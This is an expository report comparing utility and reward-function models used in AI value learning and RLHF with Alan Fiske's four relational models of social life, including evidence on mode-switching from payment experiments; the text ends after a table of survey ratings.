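# Relational Models and Utility Functions as Accounts of Human Values in AI Value Learning

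## What value learning assumes about human preferences

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to infer what people value from their behaviour, judgements or words, so that an AI system can act on it. Most of its methods fit one numerical scale to people's choices, with higher numbers for the things a person prefers, and the system then works towards high numbers. On a rival account, with roots in anthropology and psychology, people value things through the kinds of relationship they have, and a single scale does not capture this.

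Suppose a man asks his neighbour to help him carry a sofa upstairs, and she gladly does it for nothing. If he had offered her 20 dollars, she would have taken offence. She doesn't object to money in general, since last month she sold him an old lamp for the same amount. If only who gets what mattered, she should prefer the paid job to the free one, because the labour is the same and she ends up 20 dollars richer.

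On the relational view, the offer turns a favour between neighbours into a hired job, and favours and jobs have different rules. The anthropologist Alan Fiske sorts relationships into four kinds: communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing. On the single-utility view, one utility or reward function over outcomes represents her values well enough for value learning, and the insult is one more thing she dislikes. To judge between the two views, we need some idea of what such a function is and how a machine learns one.

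### Preferences and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. Many economists identify preference with choice itself and speak of "revealed preference", while most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains the choice. On the economists' view, "carried the sofa unpaid" fully describes the neighbour's preference. On the philosophers' view, there is a further fact about why she chose as she did, and a learner can miss it while matching every choice she has made so far.

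An outcome is a result of a choice, described by who gets what. The relationship in which it came about is part of the outcome only if the description explicitly includes it. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If only the order of preference matters, any numbers in the right order will do. To measure how much more someone prefers one outcome to another, decision theorists use gambles.

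Suppose, as in the encyclopedia's example, that a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She can choose between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery over the other two cities. If she finds them equally good when the lottery has a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The two scales carry the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

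John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when this procedure works. Their theorem rests on four axioms about preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
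- Independence: a preference for B over A survives when each becomes part of a gamble with the same chance of some third result.

If a person's preferences obey all four axioms, she ranks lotteries as if by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries this way obeys the axioms. Such preferences determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit. The "as if" matters because the theorem doesn't require anyone to have numbers in her head.

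People do break these axioms. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a sure 2,400 dollars over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the 66% chance of 2,400 is removed from both options, many of them choose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400. This switch violates independence, because the same part was removed from both options.

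But the neighbour's preferences don't violate any of the four axioms. The axioms don't require her to prefer more money to less, so a utility function can rank the free job above the paid one without contradiction. A problem arises when someone assumes that the value she put on 20 dollars in the lamp sale also applies to the sofa.

### From choices to a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a system, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function, the machine-learning counterpart of a utility function, assigns a number to each state, action or response. The utility of a whole course of events is usually the sum of the rewards along the way. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this sum works only if the description of each state includes everything about the past that matters. Without careful design,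 therefore, a reward function cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise.

Programmers can write down a reward for winning a board game, but they can't write one down for most of what people care about, so they try to infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that observed behaviour maximises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) sets out methods for this that assume the behaviour is optimal.

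Assuming that people act optimally for some reward function leaves two problems. First, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that gives zero to everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. The learner therefore needs a further rule for choosing among candidates. Second, people make mistakes. The usual fix, called Boltzmann rationality, is to assume that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its expected utility. A single parameter sets how reliable the person is, from random choice to perfect optimisation.

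A more direct route is to ask. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned a reward function from the answers while the system trained on the rewards that the network predicted. To turn answers into rewards they used a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two options, then

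P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(a)-r(b))))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Let the free sofa job have a reward of 2 and the paid one a reward of 0. The difference is 2, exp(-2) is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 is about 0.88. The formula thus predicts that the neighbour picks the free job 88 times in 100. In practice the learner works in the other direction: it sees the choices and adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit them.

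Rewards of 102 and 100 would give the same 0.88, so the zero point is arbitrary, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern result. But von Neumann and Morgenstern measured strength of preference by the risks a person will accept, while the Bradley-Terry formula measures it by how consistently people choose one option over the other. A gap of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1. If annotators split evenly, the gap is zero, whether each of them is indifferent or half feel strongly one way and half the other.

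The procedure also shapes the data before any fitting begins. Christiano and colleagues let people answer that two clips were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded ties in the database but left out pairs that people could not compare, so the learner's data contained no evidence of failures of completeness, the first of the four axioms.

The method still worked. The system learned complex tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment, and about an hour of comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no ready-made reward function. Developers later applied the same method to language models, using pairs of written answers instead of clips, an approach known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Bradley-Terry formula is still in use. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes a simulated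 robot arm that learns from preferences supplied by a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The paper also compares Bradley-Terry with a related formula for ranking whole lists.

### Preferentism

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) objects that the standard concept of a preference treats it as a black box, with an output and no internal structure. One of its examples comes from American property law, which once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala argues that landowners lost little by the change and that it made air travel possible. A learner that had recorded only the old preference for owning the airspace, without the reasons behind it, could not have worked that out.

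Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the view they criticise preferentism and divide it into four theses. The first is that human behaviour is well modelled as roughly maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The second is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and that designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard. The third is that an AI system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. The fourth is that a system aligned with many people satisfies their preferences added together in some way.

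In the sofa case, a woman welcomes 20 dollars on one day and resents it on another. The case tests the thesis about description, which here is the claim that one function over outcomes is a good model of her. The thesis about serving one person depends on this claim, because a system needs a faithful model of her preferences to satisfy them. Whether rational agents must maximise expected utility and how to combine different people's preferences are separate disputes.

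Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people willingly trade one value off against another and a single reward can be adequate. They object to standard reward learning for systems that assist a person across many settings for a long time, because it treats preferences as fixed and as independent of other people and of social norms. They would align such systems with norms suited to the system's social role. They also describe their paper as broad by design, with brief arguments and no decisive case for any one thesis, so it is better read as an overview of the disagreement than as a refutation.

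### How common the assumption is

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) scored 94 papers on value alignment against a list of questions. Of these, 79% neither defined "values" nor described what the term meant, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, as part of their technical framework. Only 3% gave what anthropologists would call a thick description of values, one that places them in the social life of the people who hold them, while another 66% gave a thin description.

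The way the sample was chosen favours this result. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers: the one by Christiano and colleagues and three on training language-model assistants. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite those four, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Papers that cite work on preference training often use preference training themselves, which is why Smart and colleagues call the 87% unsurprising. The count describes one large, much-cited family of research up to 2024, not how researchers outside that family think about values.

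Annotators also agreed more on some questions than on others. Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On utility maximisation, kappa was a modest 0.365, although annotators gave the same answer 84% of the time. (Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers fall on one side.) On thin versus thick descriptions, kappa was 0.239 and annotators gave the same answer only 53% of the time, so the 3% figure is one of the less reliable results.

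Smart and colleagues also argue that anyone who adopts preference optimisation accepts certain beliefs about human values, for instance that they are individual, static and reducible to one dimension. That seems too strong. An engineer can fit a Bradley-Terry model without holding these beliefs, just as a statistician can fit a straight line while knowing that the true relationship isn't linear. But the statistician's line only summarises the data, whereas an AI system pursues the function it has fitted, so an error in the fit can become an error in what the system does.

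### Four separate questions

"Do people have utility functions?" can mean at least four things, and a person may consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

It is almost always easy to find a utility function that represents a person's behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that with no limits on its form, a function can assign a utility of one to exactly the sequence of actions the person took. Such a function exists for the neighbour too, but we learn nothing about her from its existence, so it isn't evidence against the relational view.

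A function that only records past choices can't predict what she will do if the man offers a bottle of wine instead of cash, if he asks for help a fifth time without ever returning the favour, or if the neighbour turns out to move furniture for a living. To be useful, the function has to be compact enough to apply to new cases like these, and the two views may differ in which cases they predict correctly.

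A utility function that predicts a person's choices well may depend on who is her friend and who is her customer. If a machine's data covers only tasks, payments and choices, it may not be able to learn that function, even with more data of the same kind.

A utility function that predicts people's choices may still be a poor guide for an AI system to act on. Sotala describes a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so end up with two. A function fitted to those choices would rank two treats above five and might well predict the next child's choice, but a machine that acted on it would give each child the smaller tray.

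## The four relational models

To explain why offering a neighbour 20 dollars can be an insult, the relational view needs a list of the kinds of relationship and the rules for each. Alan Fiske developed his list from fieldwork in a village of the Moose, a people of Burkina Faso, where he found the same four patterns in every part of social life. In *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality*, Fiske (1992) argues that people in all cultures use just these four patterns to conduct, understand and judge most of their dealings with one another. He calls the patterns relational models, but this report calls them modes because "model" can also mean an AI system or a set of equations.

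According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory*, Fiske combined ideas about norms from the sociologist Max Weber, the psychologist Jean Piaget and the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, and then explored the result among the Moose people. Fiske holds that people want relationships partly for their own sake, and he objected to explaining them only as a means to individual ends or as limits on individual desires. If he is right, the neighbour who carries the sofa does so partly because she wants to be a good neighbour.

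### One bill, four ways to pay

Suppose four people have had dinner together. Their dishes cost 48, 36, 24 and 12 dollars, so the bill is 120.

In communal sharing, the members of a group treat one another as equivalent and don't keep track of who gives what. Whoever has money pays the 120 dollars. Fiske compares this to guests at a party drinking from one punch bowl. It doesn't matter if one person gives more than the others for years, but everyone has a duty to share with any member in need. The Moose treat land this way. When Fiske's family moved to the village, they chose where to build their compound, and nobody expected payment for the land.

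In authority ranking, people are ordered by rank. Lower-ranked people owe deference to those above them, who owe them protection. The senior person pays the 120 dollars as part of looking after the others.

In equality matching, people keep track of imbalances and restore one-to-one balance. If diners split a bill this way and each pays 30 dollars, the one whose dishes cost 12 dollars has no grounds for complaint, because the rule requires equal payments regardless of what each person ate.

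In market pricing, people relate through ratios, such as prices, wages or shares in proportion to contribution. When diners split a bill this way, each pays for their own dishes, so someone who ordered 40% of the food pays 40% of the bill. Market pricing usually involves money but doesn't require it. Fiske also counts cost-benefit analysis and expected utility calculations as market pricing.

Sometimes none of the four models applies. In an asocial interaction, one person uses others purely as a means to an end, like a diner who slips out before the bill comes, knowing what the others expect. In a null relationship, people take no account of each other. The four diners have a null relationship with strangers across the room, and Fiske thinks most people have one with most of humanity most of the time. People who pay for their own dishes under market pricing still hold one another to a shared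 standard and would be angry if someone broke it, so market pricing is not asocial.

Three of the modes can lead to the same payment. One person might pay 120 dollars because she has the money, because she is the most senior, or because it is her turn. The modes differ in what the others owe her afterward. They owe her a dinner if it was her turn, respect if she paid as the most senior, and nothing in particular if she paid because she had the money, which is communal sharing.

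### Implementation rules

Fiske thinks that no mode can work until a culture fills in the details, using what he calls implementation rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five kinds that he identified. The first determines where a mode applies: in some cultures rank structures marriage, while in others people find that immoral. The second determines who fills which place, such as who belongs to the group or who counts as senior. The third defines what counts as the same thing, or as an honour. The fourth covers how people signal a relationship, for instance by the size of an office or the height of a throne. The fifth concerns how much a culture favours each mode in general.

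So two groups of diners could use the same model and pay differently. Under authority ranking, seniority might depend on age in one place and official position in another, and a local rule might even have the juniors pay for their senior as a mark of respect. Under equality matching, the four could pay 30 dollars each tonight or take turns paying over four dinners, in which case they need to know how long they can wait and what counts as an equal dinner. Fiske asks, for example, whether a hamburger can repay a filet mignon. Under market pricing, they could split the bill by income instead of by what each person ordered, so a diner with 45% of the group's combined income would pay 54 of the 120 dollars. Even under communal sharing, people need to know whether a cousin who came only for coffee is part of the group.

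These differences can be large. Moose kin in a close communal relationship share living space, work, child care, food and possessions to a degree that Fiske says most Americans would find intolerable. Americans in such relationships share thoughts, feelings and personal history to a degree the Moose would find inconceivable. Each group seems to the other to have no privacy. Cultures that use the same models can also disagree about where each applies. A brother who tells his adult sister to cook for him acts unjustly in a culture that treats siblings as equals, but properly in one that ranks him above her.

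In an experiment that Fiske describes, Törnblom and Jonsson asked Swedish nursing students to judge the fairness of three versions of equality matching (equal treatment, equal results, equal opportunity) and three of market pricing (reward in proportion to productivity, effort or ability) as ways of distributing rewards. These versions accounted for the largest part of the variation in the students' judgements. Which version seemed fair also depended on whether the setting was a soccer match or a track meet, and on whether rewards were being given or withheld. So even within one culture, a learner that had correctly identified the relational model would still need to know which version people considered fair in the situation.

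### The formal structure

Fiske noticed that the four modes correspond to the four classic types of measurement scale. A nominal scale sorts things into categories, as a pass/fail exam does. An ordinal scale ranks them. An interval scale has equal units but no true zero, so 20 degrees Celsius is ten degrees warmer than 10 degrees but not twice as warm. A ratio scale, such as weight or price, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

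| Mode | Scale | What people attend to | A change that leaves the mode undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Nominal | Who is in the group | Any reshuffling of payments within the group |
| Authority ranking | Ordinal | Who is above whom | Any change in the distance between ranks that keeps their order |
| Equality matching | Interval | Differences | Adding the same amount for everyone |
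| Market pricing | Ratio | Proportions | Multiplying every amount by the same number |

Suppose the four diners want to leave a 20-dollar tip. If they are splitting the bill equally, each can add 5 dollars, and their payments stay equal at 35. If they are paying by dish, an extra 5 dollars each makes the payments 53, 41, 29 and 17. The biggest eater then pays about 3.1 times as much as the smallest, after eating four times as much. To keep the payments proportional to what each person ate, they have to raise each one by a sixth, to 56, 42, 28 and 14. In authority ranking, the senior person pays the tip too, whether she outranks the next person by one year or by twenty. In communal sharing, any combination of payments will do, and the only change that matters is letting someone into the group or shutting someone out.

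The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these permitted changes nest inside one another. Multiplying every amount by the same number keeps the proportions and the order unchanged, equal payments equal, and the group intact. Adding the same amount for everyone keeps all of these except the proportions. People in market pricing therefore care about the most detail, and people in communal sharing about the least.

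Fiske gives each mode a mathematical definition as well:

- Communal sharing is an equivalence relation. Everyone is equivalent to herself; if Ann is equivalent to Ben, then Ben is equivalent to Ann; and if Ben is also equivalent to Carla, then so is Ann.
- Authority ranking is a linear ordering. Of any two people, one ranks above the other, and the chain of command never loops back on itself.
- Equality matching is an ordered Abelian group, which means that people can add and subtract favours, in any order. A car-pooler who owes one ride still owes one after each has driven the other twice more.
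- Market pricing is an Archimedean ordered field. People can also multiply and divide, and enough of one good always outweighs any amount of another. Some number of kola nuts is worth more than a horse.

The mathematics does not describe people's motives. A diner could track every imbalance precisely and try to stay ahead of the others without violating the structure of an interval scale. Fiske himself asks why people who attend to differences should want to even them out. He simply adds the assumption that they do, just as he adds that people in a ranking treat higher rank as better.

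### Compound modes

Most relationships combine several models. Fiske describes a formal dinner where the hosts buy the food and pay the servants (market pricing), invite guests who have invited them before (equality matching), seat people by rank (authority ranking), and let everyone help themselves to the dishes (communal sharing).

Modes can also be nested, and it matters which is subordinate to which. The four diners give orders to their waiter, and he carries them out. This is authority ranking, but it exists only because they are paying for the service, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as authority ranking subordinate to market pricing. When a judge sets a sentence in proportion to the crime, market pricing is subordinate to authority ranking, because only her office entitles her to weigh crime against punishment.

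In a democratic election, authority ranking is subordinate to equality matching. Each citizen has one vote, and the votes choose a leader whom the citizens then obey. This obedience might look the same as obedience to a king, but the difference would show if the leader lost an election and refused to leave office, because her authority came from a procedure that treats everyone as equal.

A mode can contain another instance of itself. For example, a trader who buys an option pays for the right to buy something else later. Such embedding has no limit, so the four elementary modes can produce infinitely many compound ones.

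### Moral motives

In *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, Rai and Fiske (2011) attach a moral motive to each relational model. Communal sharing has unity, the motive to care for and protect the group. Authority ranking has hierarchy, the motive to respect rank and, for superiors, to lead and protect subordinates. Equality matching has equality, the motive to keep treatment, say and opportunity balanced. Market pricing has proportionality, the motive to match rewards to merit and benefits to contributions.

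At the dinner, each motive makes a different act wrong. Letting a friend with no money go hungry violates unity, and the senior person violates hierarchy by leaving the juniors with the bill. Equality and proportionality can conflict over a single payment. If the person who ate 48 dollars' worth of food pays an equal share of 30 dollars, he satisfies equality but pays 18 dollars less than proportionality requires.

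Rai and Fiske conclude that no one can predict from an action alone whether people will judge it right or wrong. They cite sociologist George Homans's study of ledger clerks who were upset that they were paid the same as employees in less important jobs. The clerks otherwise thought their pay was fair and didn't expect better wages at any other company. A utility function based only on a clerk's own wage would not represent this complaint. A function that also included other people's wages could represent it, but would need some way to distinguish lower-ranked jobs.

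The theory describes moral judgements without endorsing them all. Rai and Fiske apply it even to honour killings, which they trace to a motive to restore a family's unity. They say that understanding such acts as morally motivated does not mean condoning them. The four motives also don't cover everything that people admire. Rai and Fiske treat honesty, wisdom and kindness as traits that make someone a good partner in relationships generally, without tying them to one mode.

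### Two similar theories

The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguish communal relationships, in which people give according to need, from exchange relationships, in which they expect a comparable benefit in return. Communal relationships closely resemble communal sharing. Exchange relationships include both splitting the bill equally and paying for what each person ordered, because the diners keep accounts in both cases. The senior person who pays for everyone has no clear place in this distinction.

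Haslam and Fiske tested which division is closer to how people think. They asked Americans, students and others, to rate how similar their relationships with 20 acquaintances were, and later to sort another 20 acquaintances into groups of their own choosing. Fiske reports that the four modes matched the resulting clusters better than Clark and Mills's two kinds. But two older theories, one about role expectations and one about the resources people exchange, also predicted the clusters well, though no better than the four modes. The result favours a finer division than Clark and Mills's but doesn't show that Fiske's is the right one.

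The anthropologist Mary Douglas's cultural theory also reduces social life to a few basic forms. It classifies social settings by how strongly a group binds its members and how closely rules fix what each person may do. *A generic model of dyadic social relationships* (Favre and Sornette, 2013) places her theory beside Fiske's, between theories that treat everyone as the same rational chooser and theories that treat every society as unique. Douglas's types describe a whole way of organising life, whereas Fiske's modes apply to one aspect of one interaction. For example, the same four people can split a restaurant bill equally and let the eldest choose the wine.

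### Categories or degrees

Fiske's claim that there are exactly four modes has two parts: the modes differ in kind, with nothing in between, and the list is complete. Nick Haslam tested the first part in two studies, reported in *Mental Representation of Social Relationships* (1994), in which people rated how typical various hypothetical relationships were. Categories based on two of the four modes predicted these ratings, and the results favoured categories over graded dimensions. The results provide no evidence about the other two modes.

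Haslam (1994), in *Categories of social relationship*, used taxometric analysis, a statistical method for testing whether relationships fall into separate kinds or differ by degree. Suppose two features of relationships, such as sharing food and not counting favours, tend to go together. If this is only because they mark two separate kinds of relationship, the correlation should largely disappear within each kind, whereas if they mark a matter of degree, it should persist along the whole scale. Haslam found the pattern expected from separate kinds.

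Later work gives some reason for caution about this method. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam et al., 2020) collected 317 taxometric findings from 183 articles, and those favouring dimensions outnumbered those favouring categories by five to one. The findings concerned personality and psychopathology, so they don't contradict the earlier result on relationships. But they show that apparent types often turn out to be matters of degree, which makes it more important for other researchers to repeat the 1994 analyses.

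Further evidence comes from everyday mistakes. Fiske, Haslam and Susan Fiske ran seven studies of people who confused one person with another. Two dealt with calling someone by the wrong name, one with misremembering who had been present, one with directing an action at the wrong person, and three with all of these. Fiske reports that in all seven, people tended to confuse acquaintances they interacted with in the same mode. They also confused people of the same sex, race or similar age, and people they described by the same role term. The effect of the mode was independent of most of the personal attributes.

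Fiske (1993), in *Social Errors in 4 Cultures*, then studied Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Vai people (the Vai come from Liberia and Sierra Leone) living in the United States. Few spoke English well or took much part in American culture. Fiske reports that the results matched the American ones, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to American culture.

Mistakes about names could also be explained by semantic categories such as family. *All my children* (2016) reports five studies with more than 1,700 participants, in which people often called a familiar person by the name of someone else in the same semantic category. A mother who calls her daughter by her son's name may do so because both are family, or because she shares communally with both. The two explanations make different predictions for a man who shares freely with one cousin and keeps strict accounts with another.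 If relational modes matter independently of semantic category, he should confuse a close friend with the cousin he shares with more often than with the other cousin. Fiske's statistical controls address this problem, but a study built around such cases would be more convincing.

The largest body of evidence for graded dimensions is also the most recent. Cheng, Popal and colleagues (2025), in *The conceptual structure of human relationships across modern and historical cultures*, drew on 20,427 participants. In the first study, 1,065 Americans rated 159 relationships, such as siblings or dealer and buyer, on 30 features taken from 15 earlier theories. The features included communal sharing and expected reciprocity. A statistical method that condenses many overlapping ratings into a few scales produced five:

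- formality, from informal to formal
- activeness, from distant to close
- valence, from hostile to friendly
- exchange, from symbolic things such as love to concrete ones such as money
- equality, from equal to unequal power

Together these scales accounted for 82% of the variation. The same five scales appeared in data from 17,686 people in 19 regions and fitted those data better than 15 other theories did. They also appeared among 229 members of the Mosuo, a small farming society in China.

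Cheng and colleagues found categories too. They had 60 Americans arrange the relationships on a screen by similarity and sort them into groups, and both tasks produced six types: hostile, familial, romantic, affiliative, transactional and power. According to Cheng and colleagues, categories form where relationships cluster along the five scales. Transactional and power relationships look much like market pricing and authority ranking, but equality matching has no obvious counterpart. Hostile relationships are a separate type, whereas Fiske treats hostility as a reaction to someone who has broken the rules of a mode. He said in 1992 that this part of his theory urgently needed evidence.

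Fiske responded to earlier findings of this sort by pointing out that nearly all of them came from asking people about role terms, whereas people who judge their own relationships tend to see distinct types. Cheng and colleagues also asked about role terms, such as "husband and wife". A single position on five scales can't record that a couple share their food freely, take strict turns at washing up and defer to one partner about the car. So whole relationships may well differ by degrees while the rules within them differ in kind. The rules matter more for predicting how four friends will pay for dinner, though closeness may matter more for predicting whether they will have dinner at all.

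### Deriving the modes from two-person exchange

Favre and Sornette try to explain why there are four modes rather than, say, three or seven. They imagine two people, each of whom can do one thing to the other (X), do a different thing (Y), or do nothing. This gives nine possible interactions, including one in which neither person does anything. A relationship can contain any combination of the other eight, or none of them, which makes 256 possible relationships.

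Favre and Sornette then sort the relationships by asking whether the two people do the same thing or different things, whether either of them does nothing, and whether they can swap roles. This gives six categories, which they match to Fiske's theory.

| What happens | Can the two swap roles? | Proposed match |
|---|---|---|
| Both do the same thing | Makes no difference | Equality matching |
| Each does something different | Yes | Market pricing |
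| Each does something different | No | Authority ranking |
| One acts, with no linked return | Yes | Communal sharing |
| One acts, with no linked return | No | Asocial |
| Neither acts | Makes no difference | Null |

Two friends who take turns buying dinner fall under equality matching. If each pays whenever it suits them, without taking turns, they fall under communal sharing. Favre and Sornette prove that all 256 relationships can be built from these six categories and that no smaller set is enough. They extend the proof to any number of different actions.

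The proof shows that the six categories are complete, given those three questions. Favre and Sornette also propose that the categories are Fiske's modes, but the proof doesn't establish this, and some cases fit badly. A patient pays a surgeon but could never operate on her in return. Because they do different things and can't swap roles, the scheme classes their relationship as authority ranking, although most people would call the payment a fee for a service. A parent who feeds a newborn gets nothing back and can't swap roles with the child, so the scheme classes the relationship as asocial, whereas Fiske says that communal sharing is typical between close kin, especially with young children. Favre and Sornette acknowledge part of this difficulty and suggest that "unilateral" might be a better name for the asocial category.

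The scheme also records what people do but not how much. It cannot distinguish splitting a bill equally from each diner paying for their own dishes, because everyone pays money in both cases and only the amounts differ. Asking about amounts as well would probably produce more than six categories. The derivation makes having four models look less arbitrary, but the number depends on which questions one asks.

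### Whether the theory can fail

Critics charge that flexible implementation rules make Fiske's theory hard to refute. Suppose the four diners pay 39, 33, 27 and 21 dollars, exactly halfway between an equal split and payment by dish. This looks like an intermediate form, which the theory rules out, but a defender can reply that the diners combined two modes, splitting half the bill equally at 15 dollars each and paying the other half by dish. If the most junior person pays for everyone, the defender can call it authority ranking with a rule of tribute. A defender with enough freedom in choosing the rules can fit the theory to any set of payments.

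Fiske makes predictions that could turn out false. Hierarchies with loops, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, should be rare and unstable. People in authority ranking should notice who outranks whom but not by how much. Mathematicians know of another scale type, between interval and ratio scales, and Fiske says a relationship with that structure would be a fifth elementary form. Yet he concedes that social data precise enough to check the formal structure in each domain are virtually never available. His main argument for the four models is that researchers in many fields have independently described the same four forms.

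Fiske says he concluded that the theory should apply to work before he discovered a cross-cultural survey by Stanley Udy, who had found the four forms Fiske predicted. This comes close to a real test, although Fiske decided which of Udy's forms matched which mode. He also noticed that equality matching never organised the main group of workers through a whole cycle of production, and inferred that it must be a poor way to run production. Because he formed this hypothesis after seeing the finding, only new data can test it.

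The objection that the theory is too flexible is more serious for value learning than for anthropology. An anthropologist can explain the neighbour's offence afterwards by saying that lifting a sofa belongs to one mode and selling a lamp to another. A learner has to predict the offence, so it needs the local rule in advance. Fiske admits that little is known about how people select a mode and its rules. If a learner could add a new implementation rule after every failed prediction, its relational account would predict as little as a utility function that merely records past choices.

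Fiske notes, however, that people within a society usually agree to a very high degree on which mode applies, and that angry accusations almost always follow when they don't. A learner could therefore pick up a rule from some people and test it on others. Fiske also suggests some defaults: communal sharing among close kin, authority ranking between parents and children, and equality matching among people of the same age. He warns against relying too heavily on these defaults, because the mode someone is using also shapes what kind of person they take the other to be. Still, the defaults lead to definite guesses about new cases, such as that four students of the same age should tend to pay 30 dollars each.

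Rai and Fiske believe that the four modes are the foundation of moral judgement, but they point out that moral judgement could depend on relationships even if the modes are not its foundation. Similarly, a system could use relationships to learn what people value without using the modes. For example, it could place the diners on Cheng and colleagues' five scales and use this description of the diners' relationship to predict who pays.

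## Evidence that people switch between modes

Mode-switching means that people choose or judge differently because they take a different mode to apply, while material stakes such as pay and workload stay the same. If the modes guide behaviour, people should switch in this way. An ideal experiment would offer two groups the same task for the same pay and change only a cue about the relationship. It would be evidence of mode-switching if one group accepted the task and the other refused it.

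Many experiments change the payment too, because a payment is itself a cue. The pattern of responses across payment levels matters in these experiments. Suppose a man asks his neighbour to carry a sofa and offers her nothing, 50 cents or 5 dollars. If money is only a price, each increase should make her a little more willing. If any payment turns the favour into a hired job, her willingness should drop sharply at 50 cents and recover only as the pay becomes decent.

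Even a clear reversal can be read in three ways. On the preference reading, the offer changes what she wants, for instance because she now enjoys helping less. On the belief reading, she wants the same things but has learned something from the offer, such as that the sofa is heavy or that the man thinks she is greedy. On the norm reading, a different rule now applies, under which she owes him nothing until he pays a fair wage.

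Accepting that a rule applies is also a kind of belief, so the last two readings can be hard to tell apart. But a belief about facts should change with better information. If she refused because she thought the sofa was heavy, she should agree once she learns that it is light, whereas the weight should matter much less if she refused because hired work deserves a proper wage. The relational view depends on the norm reading being right at least some of the time.

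### Small payments and gifts

In *Effort for Payment*, Heyman and Ariely (2004) took their hypotheses from Fiske's theory. They called market pricing a "money market", in which people work harder for more pay. They grouped the other three modes as a "social market", in which people do their best whatever they receive. They predicted that cash would put people in the money market, while a gift or no payment would leave them in the social market.

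In the first experiment, 614 students at Berkeley and MIT read about someone who needed help loading a sofa into a van. They rated, on an 11-point scale, how likely the average student was to help. Depending on the version, the helper got nothing, cash (50 cents or 5 dollars), sweets of similar value, or sweets with the price stated. Students expected less help for 50 cents than for nothing, and more for 5 dollars than for 50 cents. The size of the gift made no detectable difference for sweets without a stated price, but when the price was stated, ratings followed the same pattern as for cash.

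The other two experiments measured real effort. Heyman and Ariely had 159 students drag as many circles as they could across a screen in three minutes, a deliberately dull task. Students who got 10 cents dragged fewer circles than students who got nothing, while five jelly beans had no such effect. Heyman and Ariely then timed how long 90 students kept trying to solve a number puzzle that had no solution. Students who got 50 cents, or a chocolate bar described as costing 50 cents, gave up sooner than students who got nothing. Unpaid students also lasted about 40 seconds longer than students who got 5 dollars, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

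*Expression of Concern* (Bauer and Ariely, 2021) lists 13 places where the test statistics from these experiments do not match the p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. In six of them, the recalculated result is no longer statistically significant. These six include every result originally reported as significant in the puzzle experiment. None of the six comes from the circle-dragging experiment. Ariely could not find the original data.

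Francis (2023), in *Letter to the Editors of Psychological Science*, suggests that Heyman and Ariely mislabelled t-values as F-values. Researchers can report a comparison of this kind as a t-value or as its square, an F-value. Heyman and Ariely give one result as an F of 2.52 with a p-value of .014. An F of 2.52 would have a p-value of .116, but a t of 2.52 has a p-value of exactly .014. Relabelling every F as a t leaves only one mismatch between a statistic and its p-value, and the averages in the original graphs also fit this explanation. Francis concludes that the original inferences "might be valid", which offers some reassurance but does not replace new data.

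In *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help*, Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the sofa survey in two studies, registering their analysis plans in advance. In one study, 2,203 Americans read one version each. In the other, 999 British participants read every version, starting with the one that didn't mention payment. The table shows the average ratings.

| Offer to the helper | Americans (one version each) | British (all versions) |
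|---|---|---|
| Payment not mentioned | 6.15 | 5.15 |
| "No payment" stated | 5.78 | 5.47 |
| 50 cents | 3.63 | 5.35 |
| 5 dollars | 7.15 | 7.98 |
| Small gift | 5.14 | 5.63 |
| Larger gift | 6.31 | 6.77 |
| Small gift, price stated | 4.75 | 5.43 |
| Larger gift, price stated | 5.86 | 6.68 |

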